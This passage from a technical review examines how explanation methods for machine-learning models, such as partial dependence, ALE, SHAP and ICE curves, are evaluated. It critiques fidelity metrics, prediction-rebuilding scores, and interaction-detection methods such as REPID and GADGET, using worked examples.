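In theory, refitting yields no gain when features are independent, so Selbæk and Hammer propose using the gain to detect dependence. This takes one extra regression and doesn't require a model of the feature distribution. They tested the idea on the synthetic designs, where they had set the correlation. The table gives the gain for PD as a percentage of the score with weights of 1.

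| Correlation | Boosted trees | Random forest | Neural network | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (five designs) | −0.1 to 0.3 | −4.1 to −1.5 | −0.3 to 0.3 | −0.4 to 0.1 |
| 0.30 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 0.60 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 18.0 | 7.2 |
| 0.85 | 7.1 | 3.9 | 59.0 | 38.0 |

When features are uncorrelated, the gain is near zero, apart from a small loss for random forests. It mostly grows as the correlation increases. But the same data at a correlation of 0.85 gave gains from 3.9% to 59%, so the gain doesn't measure how dependent the features are. Anything else that puts a curve on the wrong scale, such as LIME's shrunken slopes, also produces a gain.

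A gain of zero means only that rescaling the curves wouldn't help. It doesn't prove that the features are independent, because the PD curves of an additive model reproduce its predictions perfectly however correlated the features are, so refitting can't improve them.

Selbæk and Hammer suggest that the smooth models gained most because they return inflated or deflated predictions in regions without data, which puts their PD curves on the wrong scale, but they didn't test this. The worked example has a gain of 49% without any extrapolation error, so there may be another explanation. Neural networks and support vector machines may have learned the product terms and extended them into the empty corners, where PD averages them away. Trees tend to miss interactions in those corners, as Grömping noticed with random forests. If so, the models with the lower PD scores could have had the more accurate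 PD curves.

In Selbæk and Hammer's results on real data, letting the weights differ from 1 raised the score for PD from 0.702 to 0.805, a gain of 15%, and the score for SHAP by 3%. They state that keeping all weights at 1 lowers R² by only 1% to 2% on the real datasets, but that figure comes from the synthetic designs with a correlation of 0.3.

### Where SHAP's advantage comes from

SHAP's curves, unlike PD's, come from binning, which averages Shapley values over rows that actually have a given feature value. To check whether binning alone explained SHAP's lead, Selbæk and Hammer binned the model's predictions in the same way, without Shapley values. After refitting, this control scored 0.781, compared with 0.805 for PD, 0.806 for ALE and 0.823 for SHAP. They conclude that SHAP's advantage comes from its attributions and that the control lost to every method, though the evidence for ALE's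 lead over the control is weaker (p = 0.08).

Binned predictions estimate the conditional-mean curve, so the control does contain an explanation, although it is described as having none. That curve can slope for a feature the model never uses, yet it scored within 0.024 of PD. In the worked example it beats PD after refitting, by 0.982 to 0.963. The score therefore hardly penalises this error, which would mislead anyone asking which inputs the model responds to.

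The control also doesn't rule out the averaging step as the source of SHAP's lead. In the worked example, averaging each feature's marginal Shapley values over the rows that share a value of that feature produces curves that score 0.993. Averaging them over all values of the other feature produces the PD curves, which score 0.646. All of SHAP's advantage in this example therefore comes from averaging over rows that share a value, even though binning the predictions directly scores only 0.312. A better control would average Shapley values over all combinations of feature values, including those that don't occur in the data.

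ALE also averages over nearby rows, and in the worked example it does as well as SHAP, but on the real data it did no better than PD. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that avoiding extrapolation helped ALE, but the way it accumulates interactions hurt it. Noise may also have contributed, since half of the models were tree-based, and such models tend to give noisy ALE curves. They didn't run a test that could separate these explanations.

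### Whether dependence decides the ranking

On all five synthetic designs with independent features, SHAP scored slightly lower than PD, by 0.005 on average. It scored higher than PD on 12 of the 13 real datasets. Selbæk and Hammer conclude that feature dependence alone determines the ranking.

The result on independent features fits the proof, because nothing can beat PD there except by chance. The other half of the conclusion is less secure, because the real datasets also differ from the synthetic ones in number of features, sample size, distribution shapes and outcome functions. Any of these could affect how well binned Shapley values do. The correlated synthetic designs would have allowed a fairer test, with only the correlation and its side effects changing, but the reported comparison of SHAP and PD leaves them out. Dependence is a plausible cause of SHAP's lead, and the worked example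 shows how it can produce one, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

Selbæk and Hammer also removed a real dataset, *magic_telescope*, after the PD curves of one support vector machine did far worse than a constant prediction. R² has no lower limit, so this failure dominated every average that included it. They disclose the removal and admit that it discards evidence for their argument, since PD should fail where features are strongly dependent. Reporting a median, or separate results for each model, would have let them keep the dataset.

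Results from Tan and colleagues also suggest that PD does badly on these data, which describe signals recorded by a gamma-ray telescope. Their neural network had an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.890 for the summed SHAP curves and 0.828 for the summed PD curves. But PD did better than SHAP on two of their other datasets, with errors of 1.00 against 1.02 for bike hire and 4.31 against 5.10 for loan risk scores. The features in those datasets are dependent too, so dependence doesn't always favour SHAP, at least when the curves are judged by how well they predict real outcomes.

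### Good predictions from wrong effects

When features are dependent, very different sets of curves can have the same sum on every observed row. In the earlier example, the model outputs x₁, and x₁ and x₂ are always equal. The PD curves are x₁ and a flat line, and they score 1. Conditional SHAP gives half the slope to each feature and also scores 1. The curves 6x₁ and −5x₂ would score 1 too, even though they wrongly imply that raising x₂ lowers the prediction. Testing on held-out rows wouldn't reveal this mistake, because x₁ and x₂ are equal there as well.

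Scoring the curves on different rows can reverse the ranking. In the worked example with a correlation of 0.9, ALE scores 0.993 and PD 0.646 on the observed rows. If the analyst keeps both sets of curves, shuffles x₂ to make the features independent, and adjusts only the overall level, PD scores 0.60 and ALE 0.28. The observed rows are right for summarising predictions for ordinary cases, but they are a poor test of what happens when one input changes and the others stay the same, because such a change often leads to a combination that the data don't contain.

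Tan and colleagues showed how an effect can spread between correlated features. In their bike-hire data, the temperature and the "feeling" temperature have a correlation of 0.988. They doubled the number of hires wherever the temperature was between 15 and 18 degrees, retrained the network and fitted an additive model to its predictions. A bump appeared in the curves for both temperatures. The network may have learned to use both features, so this isn't necessarily an error in the explanation, but it would mislead a reader who took the curves as separate facts about the weather.

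The same difficulty affects surrogates in general. *φ-Table* (2025) notes that when features are correlated, a linear surrogate can reproduce a model closely even though its coefficients change from one resample to the next. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) cites experiments by Guidotti in which methods chosen for high fidelity still missed relevant features or gave them the wrong weights.

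### Low scores and interactions

A low score can come from bad curves or from a model that no set of single-feature curves could reproduce. In the worked example with independent features, every method misses the product term. Selbæk and Hammer use the PD sum's score as a reference for how additive a model is. This works only when features are independent, because otherwise other curves can score higher. On their real data, the other methods did so in 48% of cases.

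A better reference is an additive model trained to imitate the black box, because it looks for the best available curves whatever the dependence. Tan and colleagues trained such models and compared their errors in predicting the real outcomes:

| Predictor | Bike hire | Loan risk |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.38 | 1.91 |
| Fitted additive model | 0.98 | 2.35 |
| Fitted additive model with pairs of features | 0.60 | 2.13 |
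| Summed PD curves | 1.00 | 4.31 |
| Summed SHAP curves | 1.02 | 5.10 |

For bike hire, the PD curves did almost as well as the fitted additive model, so other single-feature curves would have helped little. Adding pairs of features removed much of the remaining error, which suggests interactions. For the loan data, by contrast, the fitted additive model came close to the network's predictions, but the PD and SHAP curves had about twice the additive model's error, so the problem was mostly in the curves or in adding them up.

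How well the curves rebuild the predictions also depends on the scale of the output. Selbæk and Hammer explained the probabilities that their classifiers returned. A model can be perfectly additive in its log-odds and still have interactions on the probability scale, because a feature has little room to change a probability that is already near 0 or 1. Their synthetic classification designs fixed the share of interactions on the log-odds scale, so that share doesn't carry over exactly to the probabilities they scored. Switching to log-odds creates a different problem for tree models, which often return probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, where log-odds are infinite. On one dataset, 60% of the predictions were exactly 0 or 1, so Selbæk and Hammer had to clip the log-odds to finite values. The PD sum then scored −2.11, which they attribute entirely to the clipping.

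## Whether standard quality scores recognise a bad explanation

Researchers also grade explanations with older scores that don't require knowing the correct answer. Five common ones are infidelity, faithfulness correlation, maximum sensitivity, complexity and sparseness. All five were designed for attributions, which give each feature a number for a single prediction. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, note that many such scores were first developed for images.

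### What the five scores measure

In the example model f = 3x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃, every feature has a mean of zero. For the row (1, 2, 1), the model predicts 3, and the three features contribute 3, 2 and −2.

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define faithfulness correlation. The analyst picks a random set of features, replaces their values with a baseline such as the training mean, and records how far the prediction drops. After repeating this for many sets of the same size, the analyst correlates the drops with the summed attributions of the replaced features. The best possible score is 1. In the example, replacing each possible pair of features with zeros gives drops of 5, 1 and 0. These equal the sums of the contributions, so the correlation is 1. Doubling every attribution would also score 1, because a correlation does not depend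 on scale. Swapping the credit for x₁ and x₂ would lower the score only to 0.93.

Infidelity comes from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. The analyst subtracts a random perturbation I from the row x. The attributions φ imply that the prediction will change by φ·I, the sum of each attribution times the perturbation of its feature. The score is the average squared gap between the implied and actual changes:

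E[ (φ·I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])² ]

Lower infidelity is better, and 0 is perfect. In the example, the slopes 3, 1 and −2 have zero infidelity for small random perturbations, but the contributions do not. Yeh and colleagues prove that the best explanation depends on the perturbations. Tiny steps in one feature at a time lead to the model's slopes, while setting groups of features to zero with certain probabilities leads to Shapley values. An infidelity score therefore means little unless the analyst also reports the perturbations.

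To compute maximum sensitivity, from the same paper, the analyst moves the row a small distance in many directions, explains each moved row and records the largest change in the attributions. A lower score is better. The score does not compare the explanation with the model's predictions, so an explanation that gave the same numbers for every row would score a perfect 0, although Yeh and colleagues call such an explanation vacuous.

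Complexity and sparseness involve no perturbation. For complexity, Bhatt and colleagues divide the absolute value of each attribution by the sum of all the absolute values, which gives shares s₁, s₂, … that add up to 1. They then calculate the entropy of the shares, −Σ sⱼ ln sⱼ. Lower is better. The score is 0 if one feature has all the attribution, and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of features, if all features have equal shares. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) measures sparseness with the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. Higher is better, and a value near 1 means that a few features have nearly all the attribution.

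The correct contributions in the example have a complexity of 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three features. An explanation that wrongly attributed everything to x₂ would score 0, the best possible value. Bhatt and colleagues treat low complexity as a separate goal from faithfulness, because an explanation can be faithful and still too complicated to understand.

### Reading a curve as an attribution

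To apply these scores to effect curves, an analyst reads each curve at the row's value for that feature and uses the heights as attributions, which changes what the scores measure.

A curve's height is an average over many rows, so a score based on single rows counts interactions as errors. In the earlier model x₁ + x₂²/2 + x₁x₂, the centred PD curve for x₁ has a height of 2 at x₁ = 2. Changing x₁ from 2 to 0 lowers the prediction by 6 in the row (2, 2) but raises it by 2 in the row (2, −2). The curve implies a drop of 2, which is the correct average but doesn't match either row.

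Infidelity can also favour a wrong curve, because with small perturbations it compares the explanation with the model's slope, while a curve's height is the feature's contribution. Yeh and colleagues warn that these two kinds of attribution should be compared separately. Suppose a linear model has a slope of β for a feature with mean 0 and variance 1. The correct curve has a height of βx, so its infidelity is proportional to the average of (βx − β)², which is 2β². A flat line at zero gets a better score, proportional to β², although it shows no effect.

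For a feature-effect curve, maximum sensitivity measures steepness and roughness, because it is computed by reading the same curve at a nearby value. A correct curve with a steep section scores worse than a flat line, and turning a curve upside down does not change its score.

Complexity and sparseness depend on how the curves are centred. If the average house price is £300,000, and one feature adds £50,000 for a particular house while another adds nothing, the centred heights of £50,000 and £0 give a complexity of 0. The raw PD heights of £350,000 and £300,000 give 0.690, almost the maximum of 0.693 for two features.

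### The graded-damage test

Selbæk and Hammer tested the five scores, along with their own score based on rebuilding predictions, by deliberately damaging explanations. They took the curves from PD, ALE, SHAP and LIME on their 13 real datasets and made four damaged copies of each set. They added random noise to three of the copies, with a standard deviation 0.5, 1 or 2 times that of each curve. In the fourth, they shuffled the heights within each curve. They didn't change the data or the model, because that could also change the correct explanation.

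For each score, they recorded how often the original curves did better than a damaged copy. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Damage | Faithfulness correlation | Prediction rebuilding | Maximum sensitivity | Infidelity | Sparseness | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise 0.5 | 0.940 | 0.932 | 0.957 | 0.757 | 0.368 | 0.341 |
| Noise 1 | 0.987 | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.887 | 0.361 | 0.333 |
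| Noise 2 | 0.994 | 0.981 | 0.961 | 0.962 | 0.364 | 0.338 |
| Shuffled | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.956 | 0.347 | 0.291 | 0.283 |
| Mean | 0.980 | 0.967 | 0.958 | 0.738 | 0.346 | 0.324 |

The difference between faithfulness correlation and prediction rebuilding could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37), and Selbæk and Hammer do not claim that their score is better.

Infidelity detected noise but usually gave shuffled curves a better score than the originals. Selbæk and Hammer explain that shuffling preserves the sizes of the heights, and that infidelity mostly measures size. This would account for a rate near 0.5, but the difference between heights and slopes may explain why it was only 0.347. The perturbations were small, at 0.2 standard deviations, and the paper describes no conversion of heights into slopes. Infidelity would then favour flatter curves, as in the linear example. Noise makes the heights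 larger on average, which raises infidelity. Shuffling can make them smaller, because a curve consists of a few points joined by straight lines, and a line between two shuffled points averages two unrelated heights, which brings it closer to zero. For a smooth curve with many points, this lowers the mean squared height by about a third. In the linear example, infidelity would fall from 2β² to about 1.67β², so the shuffled curve would score better.

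The damaged curves usually scored better on complexity and sparseness. If two features have heights of 1 and 1, their complexity is 0.69, the maximum. Noise that changes the heights to 1.6 and 0.5 lowers it to 0.55, because one feature now has most of the credit. Shuffling may have a similar effect when correlated features tend to have large effects in the same rows, since it breaks that link. Neither score measures accuracy, so a better score shouldn't be read as a sign of a more accurate explanation. The scores can help a reader choose between two explanations that are already known to be accurate.

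Maximum sensitivity did well because every kind of damage in the test made the curves rougher. The PD curves had 25 points, so in the middle of a normally distributed feature's range neighbouring points are about 0.1 standard deviations apart, which was also the size of the perturbations. On a damaged curve, a move that small can reach a point with an unrelated height. Maximum sensitivity is less useful for smooth damage, which the test did not include. If all the curves were half as steep as they should be, maximum sensitivity would improve, and faithfulness correlation would stay the same because it ignores scale. Prediction rebuilding would detect the mistake. Its R² would fall from 1 to 0.75 if the model were additive and the curves were otherwise exact. If the curves were upside down, faithfulness correlation and prediction rebuilding would both detect it, but maximum sensitivity would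 not.

Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that damaging the curves may favour scores computed from curves, and that damaging the attributions before smoothing them might change the ranking.

### Why detecting damage is not enough to compare methods

Analysts usually choose between methods such as PD and ALE rather than between a curve and a shuffled copy of it. Both methods can be estimated well and still give different curves because they have different targets. Noise half as large as a curve's own variation is also a much cruder difference than the one between PD and ALE, whose average prediction-rebuilding scores differed by only 0.011.

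Selbæk and Hammer's results show that a score's performance on the damage test is a poor guide to how it ranks undamaged explanations. For each of 1,040 combinations of dataset, model and data split, they ranked the four explanation methods with each score and compared the rankings with those from prediction rebuilding. The average rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.45 for faithfulness correlation, 0.43 for infidelity, 0.04 for maximum sensitivity, 0.01 for sparseness and 0.00 for complexity. Maximum sensitivity and prediction rebuilding were almost equally good at detecting damage, but their rankings of the methods on undamaged explanations were nearly unrelated. Infidelity, which failed on shuffled curves, agreed with prediction rebuilding about as well as faithfulness correlation did.

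A method can also score higher because it works in the same way as the score. Pereira and colleagues compared LIME, SHAP and feature ablation on 32 tabular datasets. Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time with its mean and records the change in the prediction. One of their scores, the faithfulness estimate, also changes features one at a time, then correlates the changes in the prediction with the attributions. When they grouped the results by model accuracy, feature ablation averaged between 0.79 and 0.99 on this score in every group, while SHAP averaged between 0.21 and 0.57. They suggest that the shared procedure inflated feature ablation's score. On selectivity, which removes features in order of importance and tracks the prediction, the three methods scored almost the same, with 0.49, 0.50 and 0.50 in one typical group.

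The same study found a correlation of 0.71 between complexity and the number of features in a dataset. Part of this correlation comes from the formula, because the maximum complexity rises from 1.4 for four features to 4.6 for a hundred. Complexity values from different datasets are therefore hard to compare.

*Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, *Machine Learning*, 2024) is a larger comparison, covering 14 attribution methods and eight image datasets. Most scores correlated weakly with one another, and a single score often ranked the methods differently from image to image. Maximum sensitivity was among the most consistent scores, but Gevaert and colleagues point out that it measures stability, not correctness. The best-scoring method also depended on the dataset. By most scores, DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, did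 better than DeepLIFT, which needs less computation, on 60% to 80% of ImageNet photographs. On handwritten digits, DeepLIFT did better on most images by almost every score.

When the analysis was repeated on four tabular datasets, the correlations between scores varied strongly from one dataset to another. The paper recommends a pilot study on the data at hand and a comparison with random attributions, and describes these guidelines as exploratory. The random comparison is a useful minimum check, since an explanation that can't beat random attributions is probably worthless by that score. But like the damage test, it can't show which of two good explanations is better.

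### Fidelity scores on decision trees

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, tested scores on models whose workings they could read. They trained decision trees on artificial pictures of circles, squares and crosses, and calculated the outcome from the number of each shape. A tree predicts by testing one pixel after another, so their explanation listed the tested pixels, weighted by a measure of how useful each test was in training. They considered this explanation perfect, so they expected it to get a perfect result on every score.

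The experiment used two sets of 52,000 images. The first had black backgrounds, so blacking out pixels rarely produced a strange picture. The second had textured backgrounds, where blacking out pixels left unnatural patches. The scores were averaged over 2,000 images from each set.

| Score | Perfect value | Black backgrounds | Textured backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
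| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86 million |

Region perturbation removes parts of the image in order of importance and measures how quickly the prediction changes. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that the scores are too unreliable for real use and blame the unnatural images that removal creates.

Almost all of the extreme infidelity figure, 86 million, must come from φ·I, the attributions multiplied by the perturbations. Changes in the prediction are too small to explain it. The outcomes lie between −0.92 and 0.92, and a tree predicts averages of training outcomes, so even the strangest image can't change a prediction by more than about 1.83, or 3.4 when squared. The weights describe how useful the tests were and are not in the units that infidelity requires.

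The explanation is also not perfect in the sense that the other scores test. It lists the pixels the tree checked, while faithfulness correlation measures what happens when pixels change. If a tree checks whether a pixel is brighter than 0.5 and the pixel is already black, the explanation lists that pixel, but blacking it out changes nothing. A correlation below 1 is then not an error in the score. The study does show that a score can be far from its ideal value even when an explanation is accurate in some clear sense.

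### Faithfulness criteria test different claims

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that such mismatches are the main reason the criteria disagree. An explanation is faithful if it describes the model accurately, but a list of numbers is not a precise description on its own. Each criterion makes it precise by specifying which inputs to compare, what change in the prediction would support the explanation, and how to combine the results. The paper describes eight existing criteria in these terms, including infidelity and faithfulness correlation.

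For example, suppose a model adds 30 points to a patient's risk if either of two blood tests is positive, and 20 points if the patient is over 70. A patient over 70 with two positive tests scores 50. If an explanation can name only one feature, the choice between the first test and age depends on the criterion. Keeping only the test leaves 30 points, while keeping only age leaves 20, so a criterion based on sufficiency favours the test. Removing the test changes nothing, because the other test is still positive, while removing age takes away 20 points. A criterion based on how much the prediction depends on each feature therefore favours age. Both calculations are exact, so better measurement would not remove this difference.

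Shanklin and colleagues propose choosing a criterion according to the explanation's purpose. They apply this to the notices American lenders must send to people they refuse credit, giving the main reasons. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the model's log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 points equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either listed reason. Applicants are supposed to be able to use the notice to find errors and improve their applications, which counts against the Shapley ranking. Shanklin and colleagues do not replace it with another rule,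 because changing one factor at a time also fails in some cases, such as the two blood tests.

This argument does not justify every bad score. Infidelity tests a reasonable claim about slopes, but it is the wrong test for heights. Shuffling a curve breaks the link between feature values and their effects, so a score that ranks the shuffled curve above the original does not measure accuracy under any of these claims.

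Shanklin and colleagues discuss only explanations of single predictions, but the same approach works for curves. The analyst states what the curve is supposed to show about the model and then chooses a check that tests that claim.

| Claim about the curves | Check that fits |
|---|---|
| Added together, they reproduce the predictions for ordinary rows | Prediction rebuilding on held-out rows |
| Their heights are the features' contributions in a particular row | Faithfulness correlation, with the baseline stated |
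| Setting a feature to a new value in every row changes the average prediction by the difference in height | Make the change in new rows, run the model and average the results |
| Near a given value, a small increase changes the prediction by the curve's slope, on average | Make small changes in rows near that value and average the results |

Apart from estimation error, PD passes the third check by definition and ALE passes the fourth. An analyst can therefore use these checks to detect a software mistake or too few rows, but not to choose between PD and ALE.

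## Whether an average curve hides different effects in different regions

A PD curve can give the average change in predictions exactly, even if no single row's prediction changes by that amount. In the GRANITE paper, Herbinger and colleagues use this model as an example:

f = 3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄

The feature x₁ is standard normal, x₂ and x₃ each take the values −1 and 1 equally often, and x₄ is x₃ plus standard normal noise. Only x₃ and x₄ are dependent. Raising x₁ by 1 raises the prediction by 3 in rows where x₂ is 1 and lowers it by 3 in rows where x₂ is −1. The two groups are equally common, so the PD curve for x₁ is flat.

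The ALE, conditional-mean and SHAP curves are flat as well, because x₁ is independent of the other features. Comparing the five curves would not reveal the problem, so a reader could easily conclude that the model ignores x₁. Drawing PD separately for the two values of x₂ gives the lines 3x₁ and −3x₁. An analyst who doesn't know the formula needs a way to measure how much an effect varies between rows and find the feature it varies with.

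### Measuring the hidden variation

One measure is the spread of the ICE curves. The analyst first centres each curve by subtracting its own average height, which removes differences between rows that are due only to x₃ and x₄. In the example, each centred curve is 3x₁x₂, so its height at x₁ = 2 is either 6 or −6. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, add up the squared distances between each centred ICE curve and the centred PD curve at every point on a grid. They prove that the total depends only on interactions that involve the feature, so it is zero if there are none.

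RHALE, the version of ALE that chooses its own bins, measures the spread of the model's slopes:

σ²(t) = E[ (∂f/∂x − μ(t))² | X = t ]

Here μ(t) is the average slope among rows with feature value t. In the example, every slope in x₁ is 3 or −3, so the average is 0 and σ is 3 everywhere. Gkolemis and colleagues plot σ for each bin together with the distribution of slopes, which shows whether the rows form separate groups.

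They also draw a band around the ALE curve, whose half-width at x is √(Σ wₖ²σₖ²), where wₖ is the width of bin k and the sum runs over the bins up to x. This band can be far too narrow. As x₁ goes from −2 to 2, each row's prediction changes by 12 or −12, so the half-width at the right-hand end should be 12. It is 12 with one bin but only 2.7 with 20 equal bins, because adding squares treats the slopes in different bins as unrelated. RHALE would merge these bins, since the slopes don't change with x₁. In general, the figures for single bins are safer to read than the band.

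Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu proposed the H-statistic in 2008. It measures interactions as a share of the variance of the predictions:

H² = average of [f − PDⱼ − PD₋ⱼ]² / average of f²

All the functions are centred. PDⱼ is the curve for feature j, and PD₋ⱼ is the joint partial dependence of all the other features. If feature j has no interactions, the two add up to f and H² is zero. In the example, PD₁ + PD₋₁ leaves out 3x₁x₂, which accounts for 9 of the model's total variance of 22, so H² for x₁ is 0.41. A pairwise version takes the difference between the joint PD of two features and the sum of their single curves, and divides the variance of that difference by the variance of the joint PD. It equals 1 for x₁ and x₂ because their joint PD consists entirely of the interaction.

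The H-statistic is a poor guide to how much an effect varies because it divides by a variance. Deleting 2x₄ from the example raises H² for x₁ from 0.41 to 0.90, although the effect of x₁ varies just as much as before. The REPID paper shows that the version for pairs of features has a similar problem. One of the paper's test functions includes x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1. Reducing the coefficient of x₁ to 0.1 raises the exact H² for the pair from 0.14 to 0.25 without changing the interaction. In another setting, the statistic was close to 1 for two interactions even though one was twice as strong as the other.

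### Variation from outside the data

ICE curves for correlated features pass through combinations that never occur, so their spread can come from behaviour that affects no real row. Gkolemis and colleagues illustrate this with a function of s = x₁ + x₂, where x₂ is almost equal to x₁. The output is s up to s = ½, 1 − s between ½ and 1, and 0 above 1. Among real rows, the slope in x₁ is 1 up to x₁ = ¼, −1 between ¼ and ½, and 0 above ½. Rows with the same x₁ have almost the same slope, so RHALE measures almost no variation.

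The ICE curves differ widely because x₁ interacts with x₂, and the slope changes where their sum crosses ½ and 1. For a row with both features at 0.1, the curve rises until x₁ = 0.4 and falls until 0.9. For a row with both at 0.6, it falls until 0.4 and then stays flat. Gkolemis and colleagues call this variation wrong because they think x₁ does not interact with any other feature, but the ICE curves show the interaction correctly. RHALE is also correct in showing that the interaction makes no difference among the rows in the data. Which measure is more useful depends on whether the analyst cares about unusual combinations of the two features.

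A fitted model's predictions may be arbitrary in regions without data, so its ICE curves may vary because of interactions that the true function doesn't have.

### Splitting the rows: REPID and GADGET

REPID looks for a feature that explains why the ICE curves differ. It splits the rows into two groups so that the curves within each group are as similar as possible. Suppose the example model has only four rows of data, and the grid for x₁ is −1, 0 and 1.

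| Row | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | Centred ICE heights on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | −3, 0, 3 |
| B | 1 | −1 | −0.6 | −3, 0, 3 |
| C | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 3, 0, −3 |
| D | −1 | −1 | −1.8 | 3, 0, −3 |

The average curve is flat. Each row's squared distance from it is 9 + 0 + 9 = 18, so the total is 72. The possible splits compare as follows:

- Splitting on x₂ puts A and B in one group and C and D in the other. The curves within each group are identical, so the total falls to 0.
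- Splitting on x₃ pairs A with C and B with D. Each group still has one rising and one falling curve, so the total stays at 72.
- The best split on x₄ separates a single row, such as D, from the other three. The three have an average curve of −1, 0, 1 and a total squared distance of 48.

REPID picks x₂ and then searches for further splits within each group until a stopping rule applies. The split on x₄ reduces the total by a third, although x₄ has nothing to do with the effect of x₁. Small groups can make a useless split look helpful, because a curve that is alone in its group always matches the group's average.

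In the REPID paper's main example, the slope of x₂ is −8, 0, 8 or 16, depending on x₁ and x₃. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio trained a random forest on 500 rows. A split on x₃ removed 83.5% of the variation in the forest's ICE curves, and splits on x₁ removed another 14%. For the true function, these splits would remove 80% and 20%.

They also applied REPID to a forest that predicted who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The PD curve for age falls until about 20 and then flattens. For men in the middle and lower classes, predicted survival falls steeply between infancy and the age of 20 to 30. For women who travelled in the upper or middle class or paid a high fare, predicted survival is high at every age. The splits removed 64% of the variation, so each group's curve still averages over passengers with somewhat different effects.

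REPID produces a separate set of regions for each feature. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) presents GADGET, which finds one set of regions for several features by adding up the variation in their effects. GADGET also works with ALE, measuring variation by the spread of slopes within each interval, and with SHAP, measuring it by the distance of the Shapley values from a smooth curve.

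In one application, GADGET was used on a model of the risk categories that COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, had given to 3,373 American defendants. The average predicted risk was slightly higher for African-American than for Caucasian defendants. GADGET split the defendants by age and then by number of prior crimes, which removed 86% of the variation. The difference by ethnicity was especially large among people over 32 with more prior crimes and people under 32 with fewer. An audit using only average curves could have underestimated the difference in these groups.

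Strong correlation between features can make GADGET split on the wrong one. In a simulation, the outcome was x₃ plus 3x₁ when x₃ was positive, and x₃ minus 3x₁ otherwise, so the right first split was on x₃. Across 30 neural networks, each trained on new data, every method chose that split when the correlation between x₁ and x₃ was 0.7 or lower. At 0.9, GADGET with PD split on x₁ first for 30% of the networks. GADGET with SHAP did so once, and GADGET with ALE never did. The paper attributes this to extrapolation. The data may also have contributed, because when x₁ and x₃ nearly always have the same sign, the outcome is close to 3|x₁| + x₃, and a network can't easily learn which feature reverses the effect. The REPID paper proved that correlation between the feature of interest and the others does not influence the splits, but the proof takes the model as given, so it doesn't cover errors in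 what the model learned.

PINT, a test proposed alongside GADGET, checks for false interactions. The analyst shuffles the outcomes, retrains the model and measures again how much each feature's effect varies, then repeats the process 100 or 200 times. Shuffling destroys any real effect but preserves the dependence between features. A feature passes if its original variation exceeds the 95th percentile of its shuffled results. In a simulation where only x₁ and x₂ interacted and x₃ was a noisy copy of x₂, GADGET also split on x₃ when used alone, but split only on x₁ and x₂ when PINT filtered the features first. PINT requires the training data and the learning algorithm, so someone who can only query the model can't use it. Its false-positive rate can also exceed 5% when features are strongly dependent.

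### Regions where explanations agree

Disagreement between methods is closely linked to the variation that an average curve hides. In *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024) consider a model that returns x₀ when x₁ is at least 0 and x₂ otherwise, with independent features spread evenly between −1 and 1. The importance of x₁ is exactly 0 when measured by the variance of its PD curve, 0.04 by the average squared Shapley value, and 0.17 by a permutation measure, which compares each prediction with its average when x₁ takes other rows' values. The measures differ because PD leaves out x₁'s interactions with other features, the Shapley value includes half of each, and the permutation measure includes them in full.

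Their method, FD-Trees, splits the data into regions where the model is closer to additive, in this example at x₁ = 0.02. The model is then almost exactly x₂ in the lower region and simply x₀ in the upper one, and the three measures nearly agree in both. They also give x₁ almost no importance in either region, although x₁ determines which formula applies. Reporting the regional results without the split would hide the role of x₁, and Laberge and colleagues recommend reporting both.

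The proposal to trust partial dependence (PD), SHAP and permutation importance only when they agree is too strict, because a PD curve is still the correct average when features interact. But the proposal is a reasonable warning against using an average to describe individual rows.

GRANITE generalises this approach to any two explanations φ and ψ of the same kind. Its measure of disagreement in a region, here with squared differences, is

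D = average over the region's rows of Σⱼ (φⱼ − ψⱼ)²

where both explanations use only the rows in that region. If the two explanations use the same masking, they have the same main effects and differ only in how much of each interaction they include, so only interactions remain when we subtract one from the other. In the opening example, for a row with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the pure effect of x₁ (without interactions) is 0, the Shapley value is 3 and the full effect (with the whole interaction) is 6. Within the region where x₂ is 1, all three are 6.

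Explanations of an additive model are guaranteed to agree only under marginal masking. Conditional masking can create interaction parts that the model lacks, as the functional ANOVA example showed. The features don't interact in x₃ + 2x₄, but in a row where both are 1, the pure conditional effect of x₄ is 2.76 and the full conditional effect is 0. (GRANITE's table lists the same formula for both effects, but under the paper's definition the full effect is 2x₄ − 2x₃.)

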